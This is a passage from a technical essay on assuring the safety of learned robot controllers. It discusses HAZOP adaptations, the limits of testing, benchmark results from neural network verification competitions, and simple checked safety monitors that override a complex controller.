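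Ai and colleagues list making espresso, folding laundry and boxes, taking out a rubbish bag and peeling vegetables among the model's tasks. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), makes the more important claim that the model can recombine skills to perform tasks that were not in its training data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to fold shirts with a robot for which there was no folding data. Ai and colleagues say this matches expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely. The company concedes that it is hard to say which tasks are truly new to the model.

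Other results depended on how much help the robot got. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the model succeeded at air fryer tasks 5 per cent of the time without instructions and 95 per cent of the time when people guided it. The model could not make toast from a single command. Exame adds that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks, so outsiders can't easily check the company's claims.

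These figures measure task success, not safety. Dropping a shirt counts as a failure even if nobody gets hurt, and a robot that knocks over a child might still be counted as successful if it then folds the shirt.

### Parts without a design intent

Suppose the cart's engineers replace its distance sensor with a camera and a network that classifies the way ahead as clear, near or blocked. When a bed is ahead, one of the thousands of values inside the network is 0.8. A HAZOP team could apply the guide word "More" to it and imagine a value of 1.1, but they could not tell whether this was a deviation, because nobody decided that the value should be 0.8.

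Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, that engineers verify conventional software against an explicit specification. A learned system's specification is only implicit in its training data and the objective its developers chose, so it is unclear what engineers should verify the system against.

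But HAZOP teams seldom examine the inside of every part. The cart's team never discussed the circuits in the distance sensor. It could also treat the network as a single part, whose design intent is to classify the gap correctly, and apply all the usual guide words. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) accept this approach for AI with a specific function, because analysts can predict its hazards from the function and the surroundings. A narrow function can even remove hazards. For example, a medical advice system built on a general language model does not need to be able to query the model about how to make chemical weapons.

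This reply leaves a gap in the worksheet's column for causes. When the original sensor misread a glass door, the engineer could explain that glass reflects too little light, and the team could look for other objects with the same problem. With the network, the team might only be able to write "misclassified the image", which wouldn't help it predict the next mistake.

This reply hardly works for π0.7, because the model's function is to do whatever the user asks. The team therefore has no fixed intent even for the network as a whole.

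### HILLS, a HAZOP for systems with learned parts

The steps in building a network do have design intents, which Qi, Conmy and colleagues use in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). Their method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development of the network, and the network's interior. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. A network called YOLO locates objects in the vehicle's camera images.

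| Level | Part | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data link from camera to network | No action | The vehicle follows an erratic path | The camera briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Labelling of training images | Wrong label | The network is less accurate | A person makes a mistake | Check the labels |
| Interior | Extraction of features from the image | Imprecise extraction | Wrong output | The network has too few layers | Use more layers |

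Qi and colleagues added five guide words for the two lower levels: Wrong, Invalid, Incomplete, Perturbed and Incapable. "Perturbed" covers tampering, such as when an attacker contaminates the training data, and "Incapable" covers data that people can't label.

The development level is the most useful addition. A label should match its image, so a team can recognise a wrong one and ask how the error happened. In an ordinary HAZOP of the finished vehicle, the team would have no reason to discuss the people who labelled the images.

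The interior level is less convincing. The team treats each layer as a part if the network has up to five layers, and groups the layers of a larger network into blocks such as "feature extraction". But nobody has stated what precise extraction would be, so the team can recognise "imprecise extraction" only by its wrong output. The remedies, such as more layers or a different learning rate, are ordinary advice on building networks and would not reveal which images the vehicle will misread. The first premise therefore still holds at this level. Qi and colleagues say a team can stop before reaching it if it has already dealt with every hazard at the levels above.

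Qi and colleagues also left much of the method untested. Their example covers only the vehicle's perception, although the project also used a learned component to plan its motion. A team connects the levels by matching guide words, such as "no action" in the system and "no localisation" in development. Qi and colleagues admit that this fails when experts choose different words for the same problem. They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but those in their example are only illustrative. They did not compare the hazards they found with accident records or with another team's results, as Suokas did for conventional HAZOP.

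HILLS has no direct successor yet, but researchers have continued to adapt guide words. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) redefines SHARD's guide words for a whole "robotic service", which can include sensing, decisions and movement to support a person.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies guide words such as "Partial", "Wrong Level" and "Assumed" in a 90-minute exercise where people who make AI safety decisions look for unrecorded problems without automated help. In another exercise, they search a plausible analysis for two or three planted errors. HAZOP teams could also plant errors to measure directly how much a reviewer misses.

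Others use STPA, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). STPA starts from losses, so a team does not need a design intent for the inner parts of a network, but the team must still work out why the network might give an unsafe command.

### More tasks, more deviations

In the PHRIENDS project, Guiochet's analyst considered 1,694 deviations for 9 use cases, or about 188 each. At that rate, an analyst would have to consider about 188,000 deviations for a robot with 1,000 tasks. The total would be about 90,000 at the MIRAS rate and 168,000 at the SAPHARI rate.

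This is a lot of work, but it is possible. Each of Guiochet's studies took less than half a person-month, so 1,000 tasks at the PHRIENDS rate would take less than 56 person-months, or about a year for five analysts. Physical Intelligence, which has raised more than a billion dollars according to Exame, could afford that. Language models might reduce the labour further. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using them for parts of a modified STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not measure the expected saving.

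Interactions between tasks are the more serious problem. Heating oil in a pan and answering the front door may each be safe, but not if the robot leaves the stove to answer the door while the oil is heating. A thousand tasks form about 500,000 pairs. At ten minutes per pair, analysts would need about 50 person-years, without considering any group of three. Settings multiply the work too, because the same task can have different hazards in a nursery and a garage.

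A team could reduce the numbers by analysing skills instead of tasks. If the 1,000 tasks used only 40 skills, such as gripping and pouring, the same rate would give about 7,500 deviations. This works for hazards of the skill itself, such as dropping whatever the robot is holding. It works less well when the danger depends on the combination. Pouring water into a vase is harmless, but pouring it onto burning oil can spread the fire. Since π0.7 is meant to combine skills in new ways, nobody can give the team a complete list of combinations.

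Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the main difference between specific and general-purpose AI. For a general-purpose system, analysts would have to consider every function people might ask for and every place they might use the system. They would also need to add HAZOP guide words such as "is a lie" or "is biased", because a wrong answer in words can do harm that "late" and "absent" don't describe.

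Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that analysts can often anticipate the hazards of an AI by asking what a careless or malicious person might do in its place. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from its conversations, and within a day users had taught it to make racist remarks. They think Microsoft should have foreseen this. For a household robot, a team could ask how a careless babysitter might endanger a child. The team would identify many hazards without needing a list of the robot's tasks, but it would miss mistakes that no babysitter would make, such as trying to walk through a mirror.

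### Pictures that do not fit into a small model

A small colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 brightness values. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. Size alone does not rule out symbolic model checking, but nobody can write a short formula that is true of exactly the pictures that show a person.

The network's weights stay fixed while the robot runs, so they add no states to the model. But to compute the robot's next action, the checker has to reproduce the network's arithmetic, which for π0.7 involves billions of weights. Programs that prove properties of networks directly can do this for much smaller networks.

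Engineers can instead leave the pictures out of the model. The cart's model already lets the true gap change arbitrarily, and it could also let the camera network give any answer, right or wrong. A proof about this model would hold for every possible network. But, as with late readings, the controller could then satisfy G(truly blocked → stopped) only by never moving the cart. The engineers would have to assume some limit on the errors, for example that the network never misses a person in more than two pictures in a row. The model checker could then prove that the rest of the controller copes with two misses in a row, but the assumption itself would need separate evidence.

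Even a true assumption may concern the wrong thing. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby list how its sensors classified her:

| Time before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) |
| 5.2 s | Other (laser scanner) |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle (laser scanner) |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and other (laser scanner) |
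| 2.6 s | Bicycle (laser scanner) |
| 1.5 s | Unknown (laser scanner) |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle (laser scanner) |

Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A model with a single variable for "obstacle detected" would not have revealed the problem, since the car had detected her as one kind of object or another for several seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now combine sensors in better ways, but that nobody knows how to assure the results.

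Kroll and Berzins describe a more general version of the same reply. Engineers set bounds on what the learned network may do and show that any behaviour within them is safe. This avoids modelling the network, but Kroll and Berzins warn that the assumptions behind the bounds are hard to validate and may stop being true.

### Rules that resist exact wording

"Do not hand a child something dangerous" is easy to write in temporal logic:

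G((child ∧ handing over) → ¬dangerous)

The words "child" and "dangerous" cause the difficulty. Scissors may be fine for a ten-year-old making a paper crown, while a grape can choke a toddler. Bloomfield and Rushby use the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between physical things, mental states, and products of thought such as the rules of the road. Ordinary sensors detect only physical things. A robot can measure the length of a blade, but whether the blade is dangerous also depends on what the person understands and intends to do with it.

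The usual remedy is a stricter rule about things the robot can measure. A manufacturer might forbid the robot to hand a blade to anyone, or to hand an object smaller than 4 cm to anyone under 1.4 m tall. These rules are exact, but the second treats an adult in a wheelchair as a child and a child standing on a chair as an adult. Neither rule would stop the robot from giving a toddler a bottle of bleach. The manufacturer could have the robot put everything on a table instead of handing it over, but a child could still pick up a knife from the table.

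This premise is a bigger problem for model checking than for HAZOP. The problem doesn't depend on learning, since a programmer who wrote all the robot's code by hand would have the same trouble with the rule.

### Retraining and updates

When a programmer corrects the cart's Slow mode, a colleague can trace which other parts of the program use the changed lines. Retraining a network can alter any of its weights, and a single weight can affect the response to many different pictures. Retraining a network to recognise glass doors might inadvertently change how it responds to wheelchairs. A HAZOP team that normally reviews only what has changed would have to reconsider everything the network does.

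Alan Winfield, a robotics professor at UWE Bristol, makes a stronger claim in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017). He argues that safety assurance methods assume a certified system will never change, but a system that learns changes by definition, so its certificate is no longer valid once it has learned something. He calls this a very good reason why aircraft autopilots don't learn. He also considers it impossible to tell from a neural network's internal structure why it made a particular decision.

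Winfield's argument about certificates applies to robots that keep learning while they work. Developers can also train a network and then install a copy whose weights never change, which is as fixed as any other program. Winfield calls assuring learning systems "hard but not intractable", and suggests avoiding the black box by using kinds of AI other than neural networks.

Commercial practice makes it harder to keep a network fixed. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence announced that it is offering customers access to its models over the internet. Customers upload their own data, adapt a model to their robots on the company's computers and run it there. The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly and plans to keep offering the latest ones. If 50 customers each adapted four new models a year, there would be 200 different controllers to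 analyse each year. A robot maker could avoid much of this work by staying with one version, but would then forgo improvements, possibly including safety fixes.

The internet connection, at least, is familiar to a HAZOP team, because the deviations "No, movement command" and "Late, movement command" apply to it just as they do to the cart's data link.

### Size and learning are separate problems

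A hand-written controller can have a huge repertoire. The rover has far too many possible plans to check individually, even if programmers wrote every rule in its planner.

Some learned controllers, however, are small enough to check exhaustively. Suppose a network sets the cart's speed from two inputs, the distance ahead and the current speed. Before the network receives them, the engineers round the distance to whole centimetres up to 2 m and the speed to whole centimetres per second up to 1 m/s. That leaves 201 × 101 = 20,301 possible combinations. A program can calculate the network's output for every combination and check whether the cart could still stop in time, without anyone having to interpret the values inside the network.

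| Premise | Rover with a hand-written planner | Cart with the small learned speed controller | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No design intent for inner parts | Does not apply | Applies, but does little harm | Applies |
| Too many deviations | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| No small faithful model | Applies to its vision, not its planner | Does not apply | Applies |
| Rules resist exact statement | Depends on its tasks | Does not apply | Applies |
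| Retraining changes everything | Does not apply | Applies, but a program can repeat the check | Applies |

The label "AI" is therefore a poor guide to whether the two methods will work on a controller, since the small network is easier to check than the hand-written planner. Controllers that combine a large repertoire with learning are the most difficult, because analysts can neither list what the robot might do nor read the rules it uses to decide.

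### Why testing does not close the gap

If people can't analyse a controller, they might hope to show that it is safe by running it for long enough. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free test so long that it would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening at that rate:

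e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

| Highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour as the rate for a self-driving car that causes no more than one death per billion miles, and 10⁻⁹ as the requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners. Their estimate of the failure-free operation needed to support 10⁻⁹ is lower, at about 115,000 years, because they use a weaker standard. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of surviving another *n* hours is only about even.

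A fleet of ten thousand robots could complete 30 million hours in about four months, so a very large company could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. But it would have to put the robots among people before it had shown that they were safe. One dangerous failure would raise the total needed to about 47 million hours. If the company then retrained the network to correct the fault, it would have a different controller, and the hours already collected would no longer be direct evidence about the new controller.

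The test conditions also have to match real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw their cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in the right proportions, and must judge every result correctly. For the cart, a hospital could estimate those proportions by recording a few months of corridor traffic. For a household robot, they depend on what customers ask for, which may change as soon as customers learn what it can do.

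Rare situations make this harder because there seem to be so many different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any set of tests would have included this situation.

Engineers need far fewer hours of testing if they already have good reason to believe that a system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method in which, given 95 per cent confidence that the system has no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction for the next 10*n* hours. A manufacturer can also begin with a few robots and a claim about only their first year. If the robots run for a total of 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, which ten robots could complete in six weeks. Experience from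 the first year then supports a claim about the second.

This is the best answer to the statistical problem, but the initial confidence has to come from examining the design. Engineers can get that confidence for the cart's hand-written logic, partly through HAZOP and model checking. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is hard to get for a learned system, because people can do little to control what the network learns or to inspect the network. Selecting training data carefully gives only weak control. For example, developers might remove race from the data to prevent racial bias, but the network could infer race from postcodes.

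Testing can still be enough when failures do little harm. If a robot is allowed to drop one sock per thousand hours, it needs only 3,000 hours of testing without a drop. But a general-purpose robot may use the same network to fold socks and to carry boiling water, and testing it on the first task provides little evidence about how it will perform on the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the learned parts of a critical system as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that people can understand. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to justify confidence in the learned parts themselves through training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome that research but do not think it can yet provide the assurance that most critical systems need.

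## Proving properties of neural network controllers

The most rigorous way to justify confidence in a learned component itself is to prove that its output stays within a limit for every input in a given set.

A program could answer such a question for the cart's small learned speed controller by trying all 20,301 inputs, but this soon becomes impractical for larger networks. A network with nine inputs, each rounded to 100 values, has 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30,000 years. Verification programs for networks therefore analyze whole ranges of inputs at once, much as a symbolic model checker handles sets of states.

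### A network with two units

Suppose the cart has learned to creep up to a loading dock. A tiny network takes the remaining distance *d* in metres and returns a speed *v* in metres per second:

v = ReLU(2d) − ReLU(2d − 0.2)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. This network drives the cart at 0.2 m/s until it is 0.1 m from the dock, then slows it in proportion to the distance. The property to prove is that *v* does not exceed 0.3 m/s for any *d* from 0 to 0.5 m.

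The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest value of each unit. Since 2*d* lies between 0 and 1, so does the output of the first unit. The input to the second unit lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so its output lies between 0 and 0.8. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a speed between −0.8 and 1.0 m/s. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same distance. The first unit reaches 1 only at *d* = 0.5, where the second is 0.8, not 0.

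Splitting the range at *d* = 0.1, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem:

- **From 0 to 0.1 m:** the second unit returns 0, so v = 2d, which lies between 0 and 0.2.
- **From 0.1 to 0.5 m:** both units leave their inputs unchanged, so v = 2d − (2d − 0.2) = 0.2.

The speed therefore always lies between 0 and 0.2 m/s. The split works because the formula is linear in each half, so the two terms in *d* can cancel. Simple ranges would still have given −0.6 to 1.0 m/s in the second half.

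Here, only one unit was undecided, meaning it could be on or off within the given range. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Bound propagation and branching

Verification programs try to avoid most of these cases by replacing the bend in each undecided unit with straight lines above and below it. For example, ReLU(2d − 0.2) is never less than 2d − 0.2. Substituting this lower line into the formula gives v ≤ 2d − (2d − 0.2) = 0.2, which proves the limit without any split. ReLU(2d − 0.2) is also never less than 0, but that line gives only v ≤ 2d, which can be as high as 1.0. Whether a proof succeeds can therefore depend on which line the program uses.

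Passing such lines from layer to layer is called *bound propagation*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best programs in this yearly contest combine it with branching. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the lines to make the bounds as tight as it can. In outline, such a program works like this:

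1. Compute bounds on the output. If they stay within the limit, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, search for an input that breaks the limit. If there is one, report it as a counterexample and stop.
3. If the search finds nothing, pick an undecided unit, split the case into "on" and "off", and repeat the steps for each. Some programs split the range of an input instead.

The property holds once the program has proved every case. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

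Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that neural network verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. One VNN-COMP benchmark, which turns logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables into networks, helps to explain why. A permitted input can bring a network's output up to 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could verify every network quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Four programs nevertheless solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify.

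### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its output is one of five possible advisories. A typical property restricts the advice a network may give in one region of the inputs, such as when another aircraft is close ahead.

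Researchers published ten such properties in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which gives 186 cases to check. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in 47. Faster hardware probably explains part of the improvement, and developers have had nine years to tune their programs to the same cases.

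### 780 navigation policies for a small robot

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, checked networks that steer a real robot, the small wheeled Turtlebot 3. Seven laser beams, 30° apart, measure the distance to obstacles up to a metre away. The network receives these readings and the distance and direction of the target, then chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. It has two layers of 16 units and only 483 parameters.

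The researchers trained such networks with three learning algorithms and selected 780 that had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training. They then used the verification program Marabou to check six properties of each network, with a limit of 12 hours per check. Three properties concerned collisions: if an obstacle is close ahead, or slightly to the left or right, and another direction is free, the robot must not move forward. The other three required that the robot never get stuck in a loop, turning on the spot for ever.

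Of the 780 networks, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. Of the two that passed, one was much more conservative and moved the robot forward only if an obstacle was twice as far away as the other required.

A violation means that some combination of readings leads to a bad choice, even if the robot rarely meets it, so a network can succeed in 96 per cent of attempts and still fail the check. Networks that failed also misbehaved on the physical robot. A faster search method, which adjusts an input step by step towards a violation, found 1,421 collision violations, compared with Marabou's 2,126. It also can't prove that no violation exists.

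The study also supports the worry about retraining. It checked whether networks saved at five stages of training could get stuck turning in full circles. With one algorithm, there were 21 cases in which a network had the desired property at one stage and lost it later, although its success rate remained high. With another algorithm, this happened only once.

The robot could still hit something when controlled by either of the two networks that passed. At 20 cm from the sensor, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart, so a chair leg could stand between them. Every reading would then be clear, and none of the six properties would rule out moving forward. A HAZOP team could find this problem by applying the guide word "Part of" to the area the beams cover.

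### When the output changes the next input

Each collision check covers one decision, but every movement changes what the robot senses next. *Closed-loop* verification checks whether a robot that starts anywhere in a given set stays safe over many decisions. Amir and colleagues handled a simple case, in which the robot turns on the spot. Each turn is 30°, the angle between the robot's beams, so six readings shift by one place and only one is new. Checking a full circle still needs 12 copies of the network in one check. These checks usually took hours and many ran out of time, while the collision checks took seconds.

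Closed-loop verification is harder because small errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose the cart starts between 5 and 15 cm from the loading dock and changes speed instantly every 0.1 s. A simple program might compute the exact range of speeds at each step but not record which speed goes with which distance. It would then have to allow for the cart being at its closest distance and moving at its highest speed, even if that combination never occurs.

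| Time | True range of distances | Range the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 5 to 15 cm | 5 to 15 cm |
| 0.1 s | 4 to 13 cm | 3 to 14 cm |
| 0.2 s | 3.2 to 11 cm | 1 to 13.4 cm |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 to 9 cm | −1 to 13.2 cm |

After three steps, the program can't rule out that the cart is 1 cm inside the dock, although the real cart never touches it. Better programs track how speed depends on distance, or split the starting range into smaller pieces.

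ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for such programs, had four entrants and 12 benchmarks in 2026. The table shows some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report.

| Task | Hidden layers | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
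| The same, trained to tolerate uncertainty | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Nobody proved it |

One program, immrax, simplified the tasks by letting the network react continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The robot task was also simple because the robot started at rest in a small square and the only obstacle was fixed and in a known place. The two robot controllers are the same size, so the difference in verification time comes from their training. Engineers who plan to verify a network can therefore make verification easier by training the network with that in mind.

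The spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but the computed range of positions grew too wide to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's position in a way that the programs handle badly.

Another benchmark uses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft had to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. When the simulated pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, three programs proved this for two of four starting rates of descent and found violations for the other two. Two of these programs also checked a pilot who always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer, and they could prove it for only one of the four rates. The result depends on how the pilot follows the advice, so a proof about a single piece of advice would not show whether the aircraft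 stay far enough apart.

### Larger networks and narrower questions

The networks in ARCH-COMP have at most about a thousand units. VNN-COMP includes much larger networks but leaves out the closed loop. Its 2026 main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent). The time limits below are averages.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Time limit | Best result |
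|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five physical quantities | 2 min | 186 of 186 |
| Recognition of indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, for example 0.01 mm | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| Recognition of traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to every value in a picture | 8 min | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Estimation of the distance to a car | 500,000 to 68 million | Pictures that a generator makes from five numbers | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
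| Classification of photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values in a picture | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it are much narrower. They concern altered versions of particular photographs, while a question about ACAS Xu can cover a range of encounters between aircraft.

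The 94 per cent score depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it is not the chance of success with a new network. The entrants voted on the benchmarks for the main track, and the winning team had proposed seven of the 24. Some proposers, however, removed easy questions, which would lower the score. In a benchmark that deliberately included hard questions about image classifiers, α,β-CROWN answered only 38 of 60.

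Verification programs can be wrong too. One entrant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and gave none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many programs analyse the network in exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its calculations. A speed provably below 0.3 m/s in exact arithmetic could be slightly above that limit on the cart's computer.

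### Stable answers and safe actions

Most of the questions about pictures concern whether the network's answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Researchers can state this property without describing what a person or a traffic sign looks like. They take a picture with a known label and allow each brightness value to change by a small amount.

Such stability is useful because a little sensor noise shouldn't make a cart classify a bed as an empty corridor. The two best traffic sign networks classified over 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet nobody could prove a single stability property for them, and α,β-CROWN found images that violated most of those properties.

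A stable network can still be dangerous. A network that outputs "clear" for every picture is stable, but a cart that relied on it would drive into any bed in its path. Two picture classifiers in VNN-COMP were right only about 60 per cent of the time on ordinary test pictures. A proof that one of them is stable around a picture it classifies correctly does not cover the pictures it gets wrong.

The permitted changes are also much smaller than those a robot meets. If a child takes one step to the left, the brightness of hundreds of pixels changes a great deal, and the proof no longer applies. Sometimes even a small change in the input should change the output. A cart that must stop for anything closer than 0.5 m has to respond differently at 49.9 cm and 50.1 cm, so nobody should require stability around that threshold.

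The proofs about ACAS Xu and the Turtlebot come closer to showing that a controller acts safely, because those networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs. An engineer can write "an obstacle is less than 20 cm ahead" as a limit on one input, but can't express "a person is ahead" as a simple limit on the 150,528 brightness values in an image.

Using a second network to generate the pictures partly solves this problem. In the benchmark on estimating the distance to a car, the generator takes the intended distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verification program can then check whether the other network estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a given range of these inputs. This check concerns the scene rather than noise in the picture, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. For example, it does not cover cars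 in fog if the generator never learned to draw them.

### The distance to general-purpose robots

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than 70,000 times as many as the spacecraft controller, for which nobody could complete the closed-loop proof. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls large policy models a bottleneck for many verification methods. It adds that researchers have mostly applied some of the relevant techniques to classifiers, generative models and controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions.

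Spoken requests add another difficulty. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a small network correctly classifies reworded versions of a sentence, such as a medical question to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification program checks a region that contains all the versions. The best programs resolved all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662. Some of these may not correspond to any real sentence, because the region also contains points between the versions. The proof does not cover the language model, whereas a robot such as π0.7 uses the words directly to choose its movements.

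Verification programs may well become fast enough for much larger networks, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks. But proving that a household robot never hands a child something dangerous would still require stating that requirement as an exact rule.

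## A small checked monitor around a complex controller

When a robot's controller is a network with 5 billion parameters, engineers can't prove much about it, but they can still control what reaches the motors. They add a *safety monitor*, a separate and much simpler component that checks a few quantities and overrides the controller when the robot is about to break a safety rule. Only the monitor then needs a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this arrangement for learned parts of critical systems, and ordinary machines already use it. For example, the gate switch on the palletising arm cuts the power whatever the path planner has commanded.

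### The parts of a monitor

Suppose the hospital replaces the cart's controller with a large network that steers from camera images. A monitor for it might have these parts:

| Part | On the cart |
|---|---|
| Measured quantities | The gap ahead, from a separate laser scanner, and the cart's speed |
| Safety rule | The cart never touches anything ahead of it while moving |
| Warning margin | The gap at which braking has to begin |
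| Intervention | Full braking, whatever speed the network commands |
| Fallback behaviour | Stand still until the gap has been over 1 m for two seconds, then return control to the network |

The monitor needs a warning margin because it would act too late if it waited for contact. At 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, the cart needs 0.7 m to stop. If the scanner can overstate the gap by 5 cm, the monitor has to brake at a reading of 0.75 m. That margin protects someone who is standing still, but if a person may be walking towards the cart at 1 m/s, it has to grow to 1.95 m.

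Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, require the monitor to have its own sensors, computing and means of intervention. If the cart's network and monitor shared a scanner, one false "clear" could make both miss an obstacle. They also assume that the monitor has no faults and that its sensors are perfect, and leave other engineers to approximate this with duplicate parts and careful checking.

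### From a hazard to a set of rules

Machin and colleagues' method became SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework, developed at LAAS, the laboratory behind HAZOP-UML. One of their examples is the SAPHARI factory robot, an arm on a mobile base. The base has a distance sensor to avoid collisions, but the sensor doesn't protect people from an arm that sticks out beyond the base. The method deals with this hazard as follows:

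1. **Hazard:** a HAZOP-UML study finds that the extended arm could hit someone while the base is moving.
2. **Invariant:** the analyst rewrites this using quantities the monitor can measure. Either the arm is above the base or the speed is below a limit V₀.
3. **Margin:** the analyst splits the permitted speeds into "well below the limit" and "just below the limit". With speeds above the limit and two arm positions, this gives six states.
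4. **Interventions:** the monitor can brake the base, or it can block the arm from extending. Blocking works only while the arm is still above the base.
5. **Search:** the model checker NuSMV helps to find which intervention to apply in which state.
6. **Consistency:** the analyst merges the models for all the invariants and checks that their interventions don't conflict.

The result for the arm fits into a small table.

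| Base speed | Arm above the base | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the limit | Safe | Safe |
| Just below the limit | Warning: block the arm | Warning: brake |
| At or above the limit | Warning: block the arm | Catastrophic |

In the middle row, the monitor blocks the arm even though the speed is still permitted, because the speed could rise and the arm could extend in the same step.

In the model, the main controller can do anything physically possible, and interventions only remove possibilities. A proof about the monitor therefore doesn't depend on how the controller works. This makes the method attractive for learned controllers, although Machin and colleagues designed it for complex robot software in general.

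#### Keeping the robot useful

A monitor that never released the brakes would be perfectly safe. Machin and colleagues therefore also require *permissiveness*, which means that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. Linear temporal logic can't express this, since its formulas say what happens on every trace and not what remains possible. They use a branching logic instead, in which the requirement for a state *s* is:

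AG EF s

"AG" means "in every state the robot can reach", and "EF" means "there is some way to get to". The formula is false if an intervention leaves the robot permanently unable to reach *s*. By default, the search requires the formula to be true for every state *s* that isn't catastrophic.

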